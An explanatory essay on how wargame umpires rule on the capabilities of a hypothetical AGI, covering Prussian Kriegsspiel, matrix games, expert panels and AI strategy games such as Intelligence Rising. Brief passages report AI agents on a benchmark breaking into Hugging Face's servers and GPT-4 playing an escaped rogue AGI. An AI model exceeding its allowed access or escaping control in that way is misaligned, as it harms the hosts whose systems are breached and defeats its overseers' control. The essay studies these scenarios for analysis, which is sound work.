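# How wargames decide what an unknown AGI can do

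## What does an umpire decide in a wargame, and why is AGI hard to rule on?

In a wargame, people play the decision-makers in a conflict or crisis, and their choices shape what happens next. Armies have used wargames since the early nineteenth century to train officers and test plans, and businesses, emergency services and universities use them too. Some research groups now run wargames about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

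A wargame differs from a simulation that runs by itself because players make choices. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) set aside a NATO definition for leaving those choices out. NATO has since published its own wargaming handbook, whose definition is based on players' decisions, friction from the game's mechanics, and feedback.

The umpire in a wargame gives players feedback by deciding the results of their actions. A player can order a fleet to sail, for example, but the umpire decides whether it arrives. In some games the umpire is called a facilitator, game master or adjudicator, and a team of umpires is often called a white cell. Deciding the result of an action is called adjudication, and a single decision is a ruling.

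An umpire's rulings can decide who wins a wargame. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson and his staff umpired a five-month game about a German attack on France. The Admiralty had expected to move the British Army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game only 22 vessels were running by the tenth day, the crossing took 34 days, and Germany won before Britain and Belgium could organise a response. The UK Ministry of Defence credits the game with changing British mobilisation plans. Much of the result depended on how many transports were available, which anyone who doubted the umpires could check by counting them.

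Umpires also decide which players learn what happened. In a talk recorded in *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022), Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication at the US Naval War College's gaming department, described the job as applying rules and managing information, which means determining what happened and who knows it. In one of the college's games, players submitted an average of 683 orders per move. The adjudicators had to turn these orders into a coherent story and then pass it back in pieces, since no commander sees the whole battle.

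Many games about AI are tabletop exercises, which are smaller, discussion-based games that usually last a few hours and are led by a facilitator. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one from RAND, a US research organisation, in which 10 to 16 people play senior American officials for two hours. The paper reports on four runs, each a single playing of the game with one group. Each group first had to advise the president on a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. In the second turn, the organisers used an inject to tell them that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack. An inject is a piece of news or intelligence that organisers write in advance and hand to players.

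### Rigid and free adjudication

An umpire can make rulings by following a rulebook or by using their own judgment. The Prussian army tried both with its Kriegsspiel (German for "wargame"), and *A Game of Contexts* (Schuurman, 2019) describes the change from one to the other.

Georg Leopold von Reiswitz's game reached the army in 1812. Two teams of officers sat in separate rooms and handed written orders to an umpire, who applied the rules and could forbid unrealistic moves. In 1824 his son added dice and combat result tables. To rule on an exchange of fire, the umpire found the table entry for the troops, the distance and the terrain, rolled a die, and read off the losses. Ruling by fixed rules, tables and dice is called rigid adjudication.

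Officers came to dislike the old rules. The calculations were slow and, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Distant History (including First Generation war games)*, many players began to exploit the rules to win instead of studying war. Klemens Meckel, a Prussian lieutenant who had fought in France, argued in 1873 that the tables also gave wrong answers. Suppose three platoons attack two entrenched ones across open ground and lose a third of their men on the way. They arrive equal in number to the defenders, so the rules gave them a good chance of winning. Meckel thought this absurd, because the attackers' morale would suffer long before their losses reached a third.

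His remedy kept the tables but let the umpire choose among their columns after each round of combat, according to the state of the troops. Schuurman reproduces the resulting table, from 1875. For two and a half minutes of fire by an infantry platoon at cavalry 400 to 500 metres away, the column for the smallest effect runs from 5 hits on a roll of one to 20 on a roll of six. The column for the greatest effect runs from 60 to 120. The umpire's choice of column could therefore matter far more than the roll, since the lowest roll in the second column scores three times as many hits as the highest roll in the first.

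Julius von Verdy du Vernois, a general staff officer, dropped the dice, tables and detailed rules altogether in 1876. He borrowed his method from staff rides, exercises in which officers moved imaginary troops over real ground. The umpire on a staff ride decided battles as he saw fit, but he was supposed to give his reasons in the discussion afterwards. Ruling by the umpire's judgement is called free adjudication. An anonymous manual for such a game had appeared in Zürich in 1840, but most later German wargames followed Verdy's model. Contemporaries recognised that a free game needs a very good umpire, and some thought regimental officers would do better with rigid games.

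The two types are ends of a scale. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, from CSIAC, a US Defense Department information centre, places a semi-rigid type between them and sorts methods by how much comes from the referees and how much from the game system. Pellegrino thinks an expert umpire also follows rules, but implicit ones built up from experience. If so, both methods rely on some familiarity with how the weapons and forces behave.

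### Ruling on a known missile

Umpires have that familiarity with missiles. Before one game at the US Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, adjudicators ran repeated random simulations of the naval strike missile, an anti-ship weapon, to make sure it behaved as specified. Burns and colleagues report that the Halsey Alfa student games at the Naval War College use tables that faculty and students compile from real operations, exercises, weapons tests, intelligence assessments and earlier games.

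With such a table, the umpire can rule quickly. Suppose tests show that one missile has a 60% chance of hitting a given ship (an invented figure). If a player fires two and the shots are independent, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%. The umpire rolls dice against that 84%. If a player disputes the 60%, the argument is about test reports.

Military umpires admit that not everything works like this. Pellegrino doubted that anyone could really tell him how to repel 20 bombers at sea. Craig Koerner, who spoke for the Halsey programme, said that nobody knows how to model a headquarters so swamped that it overlooks a vulnerable ship. Jeremy Sepinsky of the Center for Naval Analyses asked what the loss of a satellite constellation does to the forces that depend on it, and had no table that answered the question. So even with familiar weapons, an umpire knows the hardware much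 better than its consequences, and with AGI the system itself is also unknown.

### An attack on a training cluster

Take one order that a player in an AGI game might give. Two states are competing. The leader is the state whose AI is ahead, and the laggard is its rival. The leader trains its most advanced models on a main training cluster, a very large set of specialised chips working together. **The laggard orders an AI-assisted cyber operation to disable that cluster.**

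A player could plausibly give this order. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) lists the actions that players tried over some 30 sessions of the game that became Intelligence Rising, including interfering with digital systems and with AI-specific hardware. The umpire who receives the order must settle four things.

1. What the system can do. Can the laggard's AI find a way into a heavily guarded network, and does it need human experts beside it? The leader's AI may be guarding the network, so the umpire has to rate that as well.

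2. How fast it improves. If the operation takes six months to prepare, both systems may be better by the time it starts. The pace of progress also fixes what a month of lost training is worth.

3. What effect the use has. A successful intrusion might corrupt one training run or wreck equipment that takes most of a year to replace.

4. What each player is told. The leader might see an unexplained fault, an attack by someone unknown, or an attack by the laggard.

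The third ruling can reverse the game even if the players give the same orders. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the leader is six months ahead, that both sides otherwise advance at the same pace, and that the outage stops the leader's progress completely. After a two-week outage the leader is still five and a half months ahead, but after a nine-month outage the laggard leads by three months.

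There is evidence that the fourth ruling matters as much. In RAND's four runs, Smith and colleagues found that participants wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI for the cyberattack. If the umpire tells the leader "you have had a hardware failure", the leader probably won't consider retaliating that turn, but it will if the umpire says the laggard was responsible.

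### Why the usual sources give out

The missile umpire could consult records of past use, but there are none for the training cluster. Smith and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AGI "remains hypothetical". An umpire can start from how existing AI systems behave, but the ruling is about a stronger successor that nobody can test before the game.

It is also unclear what the umpire would be testing, because the definition of AGI is contested, according to RAND's own reports. Smith and colleagues write that some definitions require human-level performance or better on every intellectual task, while others stress an ability to reach superhuman levels rapidly. In the operation against the cluster, these definitions would give the attacker different weapons. An umpire using the first might picture a large team of competent hackers who never sleep, and ask what they could do against good defences. An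 umpire using the second may have to allow for methods that no human defender has thought of. If the briefing only tells players that a state "has AGI", two careful umpires can rule in opposite directions without either making a mistake.

AGI also cuts across the specialties that umpires use to divide their work. Adjudicators at the Naval War College sometimes sit in groups by type of warfare, so that a submarine question goes to a submariner. Avin and colleagues list some twenty topics that came up in their games, including unemployment, espionage, disinformation, religion and the hardware supply chain, and a single game often touched five or more. In the closing bulletin of one session, set in 2035, unemployment stood at 17.1%, basic income kept most people content, AGI existed, sources put their confidence in its safety anywhere between 25% and 75%, and China was about to found a small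 city on Mars. The facilitator had determined both the technical progress and the impacts of the three players' actions, though it is hard to imagine one expert with experience in all of these areas.

AGI is also hard to rule on because its capabilities can change during play, whereas a missile's range stays the same from the first turn to the last. The games that Avin and colleagues describe typically ran for four to eight turns of one or two years each, so a session of an afternoon or so covered four to 16 years of AI progress. Meckel faced a mild form of this problem. Rifles had improved enormously since Reiswitz's day, so he rebuilt his tables for the new firearms, using plentiful statistics from the wars of 1864 to 1871. An AGI umpire has to revise the tables between one turn and the next, without any such data.

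### When a game is worth playing anyway

None of this has put designers off, and they have a respectable argument, since people turn to games mainly when other methods have run out. Edward Parson, in an essay of 1996 that both RAND and Avin and colleagues rely on, held that games suit problems whose stakes justify the effort and whose complexity defeats standard decision procedures. Avin and colleagues report three conditions from him:

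- the key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several agents;
- the choices open to them are ambiguous or poorly known;
- large numbers of complex organisations may have to work together.

They add two from the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, that large changes are expected and that the decision-makers are in conflict. The attack on the cluster meets all five fairly easily. The laggard's best move depends on how the leader responds, neither side has a settled list of options, and any response would involve ministries, laboratories and allies.

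But the conditions are about the people making the decisions. A problem can meet all of them even if nobody knows what the technology does, which leaves the umpire with no basis for a ruling. The evidence for role-play has the same limit. Avin and colleagues cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who found that groups acting out a conflict predicted the real parties' decisions much better than people who only tried to imagine themselves in the other side's position. That finding is a reason to trust players on how governments might behave, but not to trust a facilitator on how long a data centre stays offline.

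How much a doubtful ruling matters depends on what the game is for. Francis McHugh of the Naval War College wrote in 1966 that a game can give commanders either experience of making decisions or information for making them, and that designers do better to aim mainly at one. In a teaching game, which is meant to give experience, a doubtful ruling does limited harm. An official who has had to respond within the hour to an attack of unknown origin has had useful practice, even if no real attack would unfold that way. The official may also leave with a false idea of what AI can do, which is why the debriefing matters. In an analytic game, which is meant to give information, the doubtful ruling becomes part of the findings.

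Avin and colleagues want their game both to train people and to explore possible futures. The second use is harder to reconcile with some military advice. CICDE's *Wargaming Handbook*, from the French armed forces' doctrine centre, assigns analytic work to simulations with rigid rules and the most realistic data possible, which an AGI game cannot have. The Marine Corps laboratory's scheme, which Philip Dupree presented at the Naval War College forum, is more permissive and matches the depth of adjudication to the game's purpose. A game meant to discover something about an unknown capability needs only plausible rulings and yields observations. A game meant to test something yields a recommendation, but it needs very detailed rulings on a capability and a concept that the designers have fixed beforehand. Designers of an AGI game can fix the capability too, by writing it down, but any recommendation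 then holds only for an AI like the one they described.

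## How does a matrix game turn arguments into outcomes?

Designers who don't want to decide an AI's powers in advance can let the players argue about them during the game. In a matrix game, a player says what happens next and gives reasons, the other players give reasons why it might not happen, and a dice roll usually decides whether it does. Matrix games have few other rules, so a designer can quickly prepare one about an unfamiliar technology.

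Chris Engle invented the matrix game in 1988. According to ShadowBox Training's *Matrix Games*, he was a clinical social worker at Indiana University who wanted wargames based on words rather than numbers. The "matrix" is each player's mental picture of the situation. Engle (2025), in *What are social matrix games*, treats each piece of information as one cell of it. In his original format, which Balagan's *Proposed Argument Format for Engle Matrix Games* revives, a player stated an action, a result and reasons.

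Matrix games have settled arguments in different ways. Engle and Hale-Evans describe a version in which another player sets the score that an argument must reach on a die. In Engle's current online version, any player can challenge a move, and nobody weighs the reasons for it. The move must survive a 50/50 roll for each challenge, so a move that three players challenge has a one in eight chance of succeeding.

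*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) also uses the name "matrix game" for games whose umpires score actions in tables, according to the resources that players hold or commit. From here on, "matrix game" means Engle's kind, in which players argue.

### One turn, step by step

Tom Mouat, a British Army major who commands the wargaming school at the UK Defence Academy, has run matrix games since 1988. His *Practical Advice on Matrix Games* (2020) recommends six to eight roles, at least six turns and at most half an hour per turn. The following example applies his procedure to the attack on the training cluster, with invented details.

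The laggard's player states an action and a measurable result: an AI-assisted cyber operation disables the leader's main cluster, and training stops for three months. Mouat allows one action per turn, because he thinks players learn something from having to choose their highest priority. The player then gives three reasons why the attack might work:

- the laggard's AI found a serious flaw in industrial control software last turn;
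- a contractor with poor security maintains the cluster's cooling plant;
- the leader has moved most of its security staff to guarding its finished models.

The leader's player gives one reason against, which is that the leader's own AI watches the network day and night.

The facilitator now checks that the reasons carry roughly equal weight. Mouat suggests counting a compelling reason as two, and two or three weak ones as one. Players often repeat an earlier reason in different words, and the facilitator should refuse these repeats.

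Then someone rolls two six-sided dice and needs 7 or more. Each strong reason for the action adds one to the roll and each strong reason against subtracts one. Adding one to the roll is the same as lowering the target by one, which gives these chances:

| Reasons for, minus reasons against | Roll needed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | 4 or more | 92% |
| +2 | 5 or more | 83% |
| +1 | 6 or more | 72% |
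| 0 | 7 or more | 58% |
| −1 | 8 or more | 42% |
| −2 | 9 or more | 28% |
| −3 | 10 or more | 17% |

With three reasons for and one against, the laggard needs a 5 or higher and has an 83% chance of success. If another player points out that the cooling controls have no connection to any outside network, the laggard needs a 6 or higher and its chance falls to 72%. If the facilitator finds the new objection compelling and counts it twice, the chance falls to 58%, the same as if nobody had given any reasons.

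Mouat calls the 58% starting point a "narrative bias" because it favours actions that move the story forward. A facilitator who wants a 50% chance can use dice of two colours and count only half of the ways to roll a 7 as successes. Mouat also lets a sensible argument succeed without a roll if nobody challenges it.

Some objections don't change the odds. Suppose a player says that the leader keeps spare cooling parts nearby, so the outage would last only two weeks. In Mouat's view, this player has accepted that the attack works, and the players should discuss how good the result is. A double six can mean an especially notable success and a double one a disaster, but no rule converts a roll into weeks offline. The players therefore have to settle the length of the outage by discussion, even though it is one of the most important rulings and can decide which side leads afterwards.

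The facilitator can also make the attack harder before anyone argues. Mouat allows a well-guarded site up to three levels of protection, and players need a successful argument to get past each one. If the laggard has a 72% chance at each of three levels, it has a 38% chance of getting through all three without a failed attempt. Doing so takes three turns in a game that may last only six.

Matrix games represent what each side knows less well. Everyone at the table hears the argument, so the leader's player knows who attacked even if the leader's government would not. Mouat allows secret arguments, which players write down and hand to the facilitator, but only for deceptions that an opponent may fall for later. The leader could have written one saying that the contractor's network was a decoy. Players must argue openly for anything that takes effect in the same turn, which makes it hard to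 reproduce the uncertainty about who attacked that divided participants in RAND's runs.

### Letting players vote on the odds

Mouat used to run all his games with the two-dice rule. He lists other ways to settle an argument, including an umpire's ruling, discussion until everyone agrees, and a panel of experts. He worries that umpired games can feel scripted, and in his slides on adjudication (Mouat, 2025) he advises that players "should do, rather than be told".

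Mouat now prefers a vote for policy and analytical games. Everyone present, including people without a role, holds a set of cards showing different probabilities. After hearing the reasons, they each choose a card without discussion and reveal their choices together. The facilitator takes the most common answer or the middle one and rolls percentage dice against it. Mouat keeps the votes independent because he thinks too much talk makes a group less intelligent. He also warns that competitive players may vote in their own favor, so a facilitator may have to stop them from voting on their own actions.

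The choice between the most common answer and the middle one matters when players disagree about what AI can do. Suppose seven people vote on the cluster attack. Three think that no AI could get in and say 10%, one says 30%, one says 70%, and two who expect superhuman hacking say 90%. The most common answer is 10%, the middle answer is 30% and the average is 44%. Mouat accepts either of the first two, but the middle answer gives the laggard three times the chance that the most common one does. The split is probably more useful than either number, because the designers can learn from it that the players have different AIs in mind.

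### Arguing about an AI that nobody has seen

The method is attractive for AGI mainly because nobody needs a model of the technology beforehand. The facilitator needs only the players' reasons, whereas a Kriegsspiel umpire needed tables of hits and losses. Giving reasons also puts the players' assumptions on record. If the cluster attack succeeds, anyone can see afterwards that the case for it relied partly on an AI finding flaws in control software, and can ask whether that is realistic. An umpire who privately put the chance at 83% might have relied on the same assumption without mentioning it.

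However, the reasons come from what players already believe about AI. Engle says that matrix games are at best simulations of human imagination. If a player argues that a ball drops, the move shows only what people believe about physics. He concludes that the games can suggest possibilities and help people plan for them but "cannot describe probabilities". If he is right, the 83% reflects how the argument went and is very weak evidence about whether an AI could get into the cluster. Engle also thinks it would be difficult to find players who can explore something outside their experience, and AGI is outside everyone's experience.

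Mouat is more hopeful, and writes that the predictive power of such a simple game continually surprises him. He relies partly on Green and Armstrong's role-play studies, which are about people's decisions, not technology, and partly on research on crowd estimates. Mouat says a wise crowd needs diverse opinions and members who each know something the others don't. Players who work in the same few institutions and have read the same AI forecasts may not meet these conditions.

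Mouat advises asking experts about technical questions, such as whether a type of hacking attack is possible, provided they can explain their reasons. He trusts role-play more for predicting how groups of people respond to each other. In the cluster example, the players would then decide whether the leader retaliates, and expert advisers would decide whether the laggard's AI gets in. This is sensible, but the advisers haven't seen an AGI either, and they would have to answer the questions that make AGI hard to rule on.

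A player's skill in arguing can also change the odds. Mouat warns that the games favour articulate people, and that senior or dominant people can take over. He recommends running the argument like a court, where one side speaks, the others answer and nobody interrupts. That doesn't help much if one player knows far more about AI than the rest, or only sounds as if they do. The others may not think of any objections, and then the action succeeds without a roll.

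Another problem with counting reasons is that several can depend on one assumption. Suppose the laggard's player argues that its AI finds software flaws, writes attack code, and adapts to defenders' responses faster than people do. Against one objection, these three reasons give the laggard an 83% chance of success, but all three assume that the AI is superhuman at hacking. If that assumption is false, only the objection counts and the chance is 42%. If the players think the assumption has a 50% chance of being true, the laggard's overall chance should be the average, about 63%. A facilitator who notices the overlap can count the three as one reason, which gives 58%. But noticing it requires knowing which AI abilities go together, and researchers might disagree about that too.

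Finally, a ruling on turn four doesn't have to agree with one on turn two. Mouat's answer is to keep a record of established facts, which come from the briefings or from arguments that have already succeeded. Players can use these facts as reasons, and they stay true until another argument changes them. But an established fact is a record of what happened, not a measure of how capable the AI is. Suppose the laggard breaks into the cluster on turn two, and on turn four the leader tries the same thing with a better AI. The leader can cite the laggard's success as one reason, but its odds also depend on who is arguing and what other reasons they think of, so they could easily be worse than the laggard's were.

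A lucky roll can also set a precedent. If the laggard succeeds with the minimum roll needed, the players will treat AI-assisted break-ins as proven for the rest of the game, and Mouat gives a bonus to arguments that build on earlier successes. If the roll had been one lower, they might have played on assuming that such attacks fail.

### Matrix games about advanced AI

*Transcript of GPT-4 playing a rogue AGI in a Matrix Game* (Griffin and Riggs, 2024) describes an online session of *QuAI Sera Sera*. Six people played social, national and economic powers, and the seventh player was ADA, an AGI that had recently escaped. The six didn't know that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, was playing ADA through a human operator who relayed messages. An umpire ruled on each action using dice rolls adjusted for the arguments on each side. Griffin and Riggs judged GPT-4's play confident and competent.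 Their judgment is about GPT-4 as a player, since the arguments and the umpire still determined what ADA could do.

A more recent game, described in *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), gives some evidence on whether rulings are consistent. It is a matrix-style exercise about the July 2026 incident in which AI agents on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The game has seven roles, including the lab, the regulator and the next generation of AI agents, and lasts six turns of one month each. A script supplied the players' 378 actions over nine games.

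Players estimated the chance that each of their actions would succeed. The rulebook converted each estimate into a target on a 20-sided die, then lowered the target by the number of reasons for the action minus the number against, up to a limit of three. A player who claimed a 60% chance needed to roll a 9 or more, and two net reasons in favor reduced this to a 7, or a 70% chance. Resources could also affect the odds. On average, players claimed a 58.5% chance but had a 74.3% chance under the rules. Adding reasons this way may well count some of them twice, because a player who says 60% has presumably already considered them.

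Epstein then had AI judges rule twice on the same actions with the same die rolls. When the judges set the target themselves, Anthropic's Opus 5 changed 15.9% of outcomes the second time and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 13.5%. When they adjusted the rulebook's number instead, Opus changed 2.9% and Gemini changed 6.1%.

These changes could affect what the exercise seemed to show. The next generation of agents took up its predecessors' work in six of the nine original games, but in all nine with a panel of four AI judges. This finding depended on only 15 rulings, and it changed every time Epstein ran one of the judges again. The finding that the actors would adopt a condition on releasing future agents depended on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games under every judge's first run and failed in one game on a single repeat.

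The study is a preprint about one exercise, written by a researcher at the project that built the exercise. It has no human umpires or correct answers to compare the rulings with, so it can't show that the steadier rulings were better. Still, it suggests that an umpire who starts from a fixed number will contradict themselves less often.

A human facilitator can add a fixed number to a matrix game fairly easily. In *ISIS Crisis*, a game Mouat uses as an example, any argument that involves a decision by the Iraqi government takes a penalty of one until a player successfully argues for reform. A designer could similarly give the side with the better AI a permanent bonus of one on cyber operations. An attack with equal reasons on each side would then have a 72% chance of success on every turn instead of 58%. Someone still has to choose the size of the bonus, and a bonus of three would raise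 the chance to 92%.

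## What happens when an expert's judgement decides?

A designer who wants a fixed number for an AI's hacking skill usually has to get it from an expert. The expert can instead listen to a player's order and say what happens, without using a number. This is the free adjudication that Verdy brought to the Prussian army. It suits games about AI because a facilitator can rule within a minute on an order that no designer foresaw. But the ruling can be no more accurate than the expert's idea of what the AI can do.

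### One umpire, a panel or a white cell

Suppose again that the laggard orders an AI-assisted cyber operation against the leader's main training cluster.

A single umpire works out the answer. The umpire recalls what each side has built, pictures how the attack would go and estimates its chance of success, say 40%. They may roll dice against that number or just announce the more likely result. Then they choose the length of the outage and decide what to tell each side. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that one adjudicator can often manage a whole tabletop exercise, which is probably why short AI games tend to work this way. The players hear only the result, so if the attack succeeds, they can't tell whether the umpire expected it to or gave it a 5% chance and rolled well.

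On a panel, several experts answer the same question. They can talk until they agree, or give separate estimates for someone to combine. A panel is slower than a single expert, but its members find out when they disagree, especially if they commit to their estimates before discussing them, as Mouat's voters do.

A white cell of specialists can divide the question instead. With invented figures, it might go like this:

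- an AI researcher gives the laggard's AI a 50% chance of finding a way into the network;
- a security specialist says that, once inside, it has a 60% chance of reaching the control systems before anyone notices;
- a data-centre engineer says that, with that access, it has a 40% chance of stopping training for three months.

Multiplying the probabilities of the three steps gives 12%. An umpire who said 40% may have focused on the break-in and forgotten the other two steps. But the white cell's figure means little if the researcher is rating a superhuman system while the security specialist is imagining a good human hacker.

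Specialists can also take on the outlook of their role in the game. Avin and colleagues cite a 1961 experiment in which people with the same data made significantly different forecasts depending on the role they were playing. A white-cell member who spends the day advising on the leader's defences may start to overrate them.

Organisers sometimes use a white cell because players doubt the facilitator, even if the players don't say so. But a white cell takes a lot of resources. Gruetzemacher and colleagues associate large white cells with full-scale wargames, which last for days and can take a year to plan.

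### The facilitator's world model

The early AI role-plays relied almost completely on a single umpire. In July 2017, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Michael Page and Shahar Avin tried the first version of what became Intelligence Rising. The game had no formal structure until mid-2019, and players chose their own roles and could attempt anything. Avin and colleagues write that the results depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", or picture of how AI, companies and governments behave.

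In each turn, the players negotiated, then took private and public actions. The facilitator decided the results, sometimes using a random number generator, and either told the teams privately or announced the results in a "world update". The facilitators tried to improve their world models by keeping up with research on AI and AI strategy.

The players' instructions made the facilitator's job harder. Avin and colleagues wanted realistic actions that weren't too cautious, so they suggested that one action in ten should be something the player thought only 10% likely. The facilitator therefore regularly had to rule on unusual actions, where past experience helps least.

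After the game, the facilitator revealed anything still hidden, and players recorded their disagreements with how actions had turned out. Avin and colleagues consider this crucial for challenging the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge. It can improve the next game but can't correct the one just played. If a player who runs data centres says at the debrief that the cluster should have been down for two weeks rather than nine months, everyone has already spent several turns reacting to the longer outage. Players can also object only to rulings they know enough to doubt.

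A game's findings can also reflect the facilitator's beliefs. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in early free-form games, teams that could neither do advanced AI research nor regulate it had few options and rarely changed the outcome. They use this to defend limiting the game to a few powerful teams. They may be right that weaker teams matter little, but a facilitator had decided what those teams' actions achieved. A facilitator who thought that protesters or small states could stop an AI project might have let them change the outcome more often.

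### What the Intelligence Rising facilitators admit

Later versions of the game had rules for AI research, but players could still propose any policy, and the facilitator ruled on it immediately. Three people ran the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied, which took place from September 2020 to July 2024. The researchers write that facilitators differed, for example, in how they resolved the nationalisation of a company and how they decided whether an advanced AI system was safe.

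Either difference could change a game. Before the American government could nationalise a company, it generally had to pass an extra check, such as one for opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. If each check has a 50% chance of success, the same order has a 50% chance under a facilitator who asks for one check and a 25% chance under a facilitator who asks for both.

The safety ruling matters even more, because a dice roll on whether the final system is safe usually decides how the game ends. If one facilitator gives a group an 80% chance of a safe system and another gives a second group 50% for the same safety research, the second group faces two and a half times the risk of catastrophe. These figures are invented. The real differences between facilitators may have been smaller, but they would be hard to measure now because the facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the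 43 games.

The three facilitators had also helped design the game, and they write that they were "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". They recruited new facilitators through their own professional networks. The original three did their doctoral work in history and philosophy of science, computer science and management information systems, although the game is also about relations between great powers. Because they regularly compared notes, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

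All three facilitators say that running the games made them significantly more worried about an AI race ending in war. A facilitator with that worry may be quicker to rule that a tense standoff turns violent, and each violent game could then seem to confirm the worry. There is no evidence that this happened, but the paper's method couldn't rule it out.

In one case they deliberately made AI progress in the game faster than their median estimates, because they wanted players to feel how quickly things might move. The faster pace turned out to be surprisingly accurate, and a ruling based on their median estimates would have been less so.

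Time pressure makes these problems worse. One player who had tried two AI wargames wanted the simulations to respond accurately to creative strategies, but felt limited by how much time the game master had for quick, ad hoc calls. In one online game of Intelligence Rising, the player running Alphabet, Google's parent company, openly broke an international agreement by pursuing AGI. The game master wrote afterwards that Alphabet could plausibly have kept the work secret and that dice should have decided whether it did, but the move had caught him off guard. In the game, China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and the United States responded with nuclear weapons.

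*Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, by a game designer, describes a playtest of *The Endgame*, in which about 40 people played AI companies, governments, investors and the public over three rounds. The main limit on their actions was the game master's discretion. Players didn't know, for example, whether they could build chip factories in Texas and do something else in the same turn. Near the end, the team playing the public tried to launch some sort of coup against the American government, and the game finished without a ruling on whether it worked. When so much depends on the game master's discretion, it can affect play even before any ruling, because players may not attempt actions they expect the game master to refuse.

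Practice should help game masters somewhat. *Two AI-risk-related game design ideas*, which is about games where people play the AIs, predicts that running one will be very difficult at first because its world is so much less familiar than a fantasy world. Experienced game masters will probably rule faster and more consistently, but not necessarily more accurately, since they never find out whether their earlier rulings about AGI were right.

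### Two experts, two rulings

The choice of umpire matters more in an AGI game than in a missile game because AI experts disagree so much. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, which described AI systems that outperform the best human programmers by early 2027 and are superintelligent by the end of that year. The same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. Kokotajlo's group has since revised its dates, but the two views are still far apart.

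Suppose two umpires, one holding each view, have to rule on the cluster attack in a game set in late 2027. The first might reason that the laggard has thousands of copies of an expert hacker, all working much faster than people, and so require a few weeks of preparation and give the attack an 80% chance of success. The second might see the AI as a powerful tool for a human team. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that automatic bug-finding has tended to favour defenders, who can use it to fix flaws before attackers find them. The second umpire might therefore require months of preparation and give the attack a 10% chance. The percentages are illustrative, but the gap between them follows from the two views.

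The experts would also disagree about how much a successful attack would achieve. If AI is improving as fast as *AI 2027* describes, the leader could lose its whole advantage in a three-month outage. If progress takes decades to matter, the leader loses only three months of work and some expensive equipment.

A designer still can't derive the ruling from the forecast alone. In the *AI 2027* scenario, American cyberattacks on China's main AI site do little immediate damage because China has cut the site off from outside networks. An umpire who accepted every date in *AI 2027* might therefore give the attack a low chance of success if the leader had taken the same precaution. Designers need to ask experts what their estimates depend on, as well as when they expect AGI.

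Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite studies in which both AI experts and professional forecasters underestimated AI progress. This gives some reason to prefer the expert who expects faster progress on questions about capabilities. But an expert who was right about how fast AI improves may know very little about cooling plants.

### Combining estimates, or drawing one

Suppose the designer asks three experts about the attack and they say 10%, 40% and 80%. The simplest way to combine these is to take the mean, which is 43%.

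Another way is to pool the odds. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the three estimates become 1/9, 2/3 and 4. Multiplying them gives 8/27, and the cube root of that is 2/3, which equals a 40% chance.

The two methods agree here, but they can differ when one expert is nearly certain. If the most sceptical expert said 1% instead of 10%, the mean would fall only to 40%, while pooling the odds would give 23%. If any expert said 0%, the pooled estimate would also be 0%, whatever the other two thought.

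Both methods hide the experts' disagreement. An umpire who rolls against 43% runs the same game as if all three experts had said 43%. The players never learn that one expert thought the attack would almost certainly fail and another expected it to work.

A designer can keep the disagreement by drawing one expert at random before each run and using that expert's views throughout. For a single attack this changes nothing, because the chance averaged over the three experts is still 43%. It matters when several rulings depend on the same belief. Suppose that players attempt three similar attacks during a run:

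| Result of three attacks | 43% chance each time | One expert's estimate for the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| All succeed | 8% | 19% |
| Some succeed and some fail | 74% | 49% |
| All fail | 18% | 32% |

With the combined figure, AI-assisted hacking succeeds on some attempts and fails on others in most runs. But the experts mainly disagree about whether such attacks work at all. Drawing one expert for each run reflects this disagreement better, because it produces more runs in which the attacks nearly always work or nearly always fail. The same expert can also rule on the pace of progress and the strength of the defences, which should make the rulings consistent.

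The drawback is that it takes many runs. With four runs, the number in RAND's paper, the draw has a 56% chance of leaving out at least one of the three experts. A designer with few runs would do better to rotate the experts. Neither approach helps if all three are wrong, which is more likely if they come from the same professional network.

### An overruled umpire

Someone more senior can change an expert's ruling, however carefully the designer chooses the experts. The standard example is the Japanese navy's rehearsal for the Battle of Midway, held aboard the battleship *Yamato* in May 1942. The usual source is *Midway: The Battle That Doomed Japan* (1955) by Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya. Okumiya was an umpire in the game.

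During the game, American planes based on Midway attacked the Japanese carriers. Okumiya rolled dice and ruled that the planes had scored nine hits, sinking *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was presiding, cut the hits to three, so that only *Kaga* sank. *Kaga* then reappeared in the next part of the game, which covered later operations in the South Pacific. A month later, Japan lost *Akagi*, *Kaga* and two other carriers at Midway.

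The battle doesn't quite fit the popular story of a commander who ignored a correct warning. Dive bombers from American carriers did the damage, and the planes based on Midway hit none of the Japanese carriers. On the narrow question that the dice had answered, Ugaki's three hits were therefore closer to the truth than Okumiya's nine. According to the same book, someone also asked during the game what the fleet would do if American carriers appeared on its flank. Ugaki himself said that the possibility needed more thought, but the planners did too little about it.

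There is also some reason to be careful with the source. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully used Japanese records in *Shattered Sword* (2005) to show that Fuchida's account of the battle was wrong on important points, including how close the Japanese carriers were to launching their own strike. These errors don't disprove the story about the dice, and Okumiya was in a position to know whether it was true.

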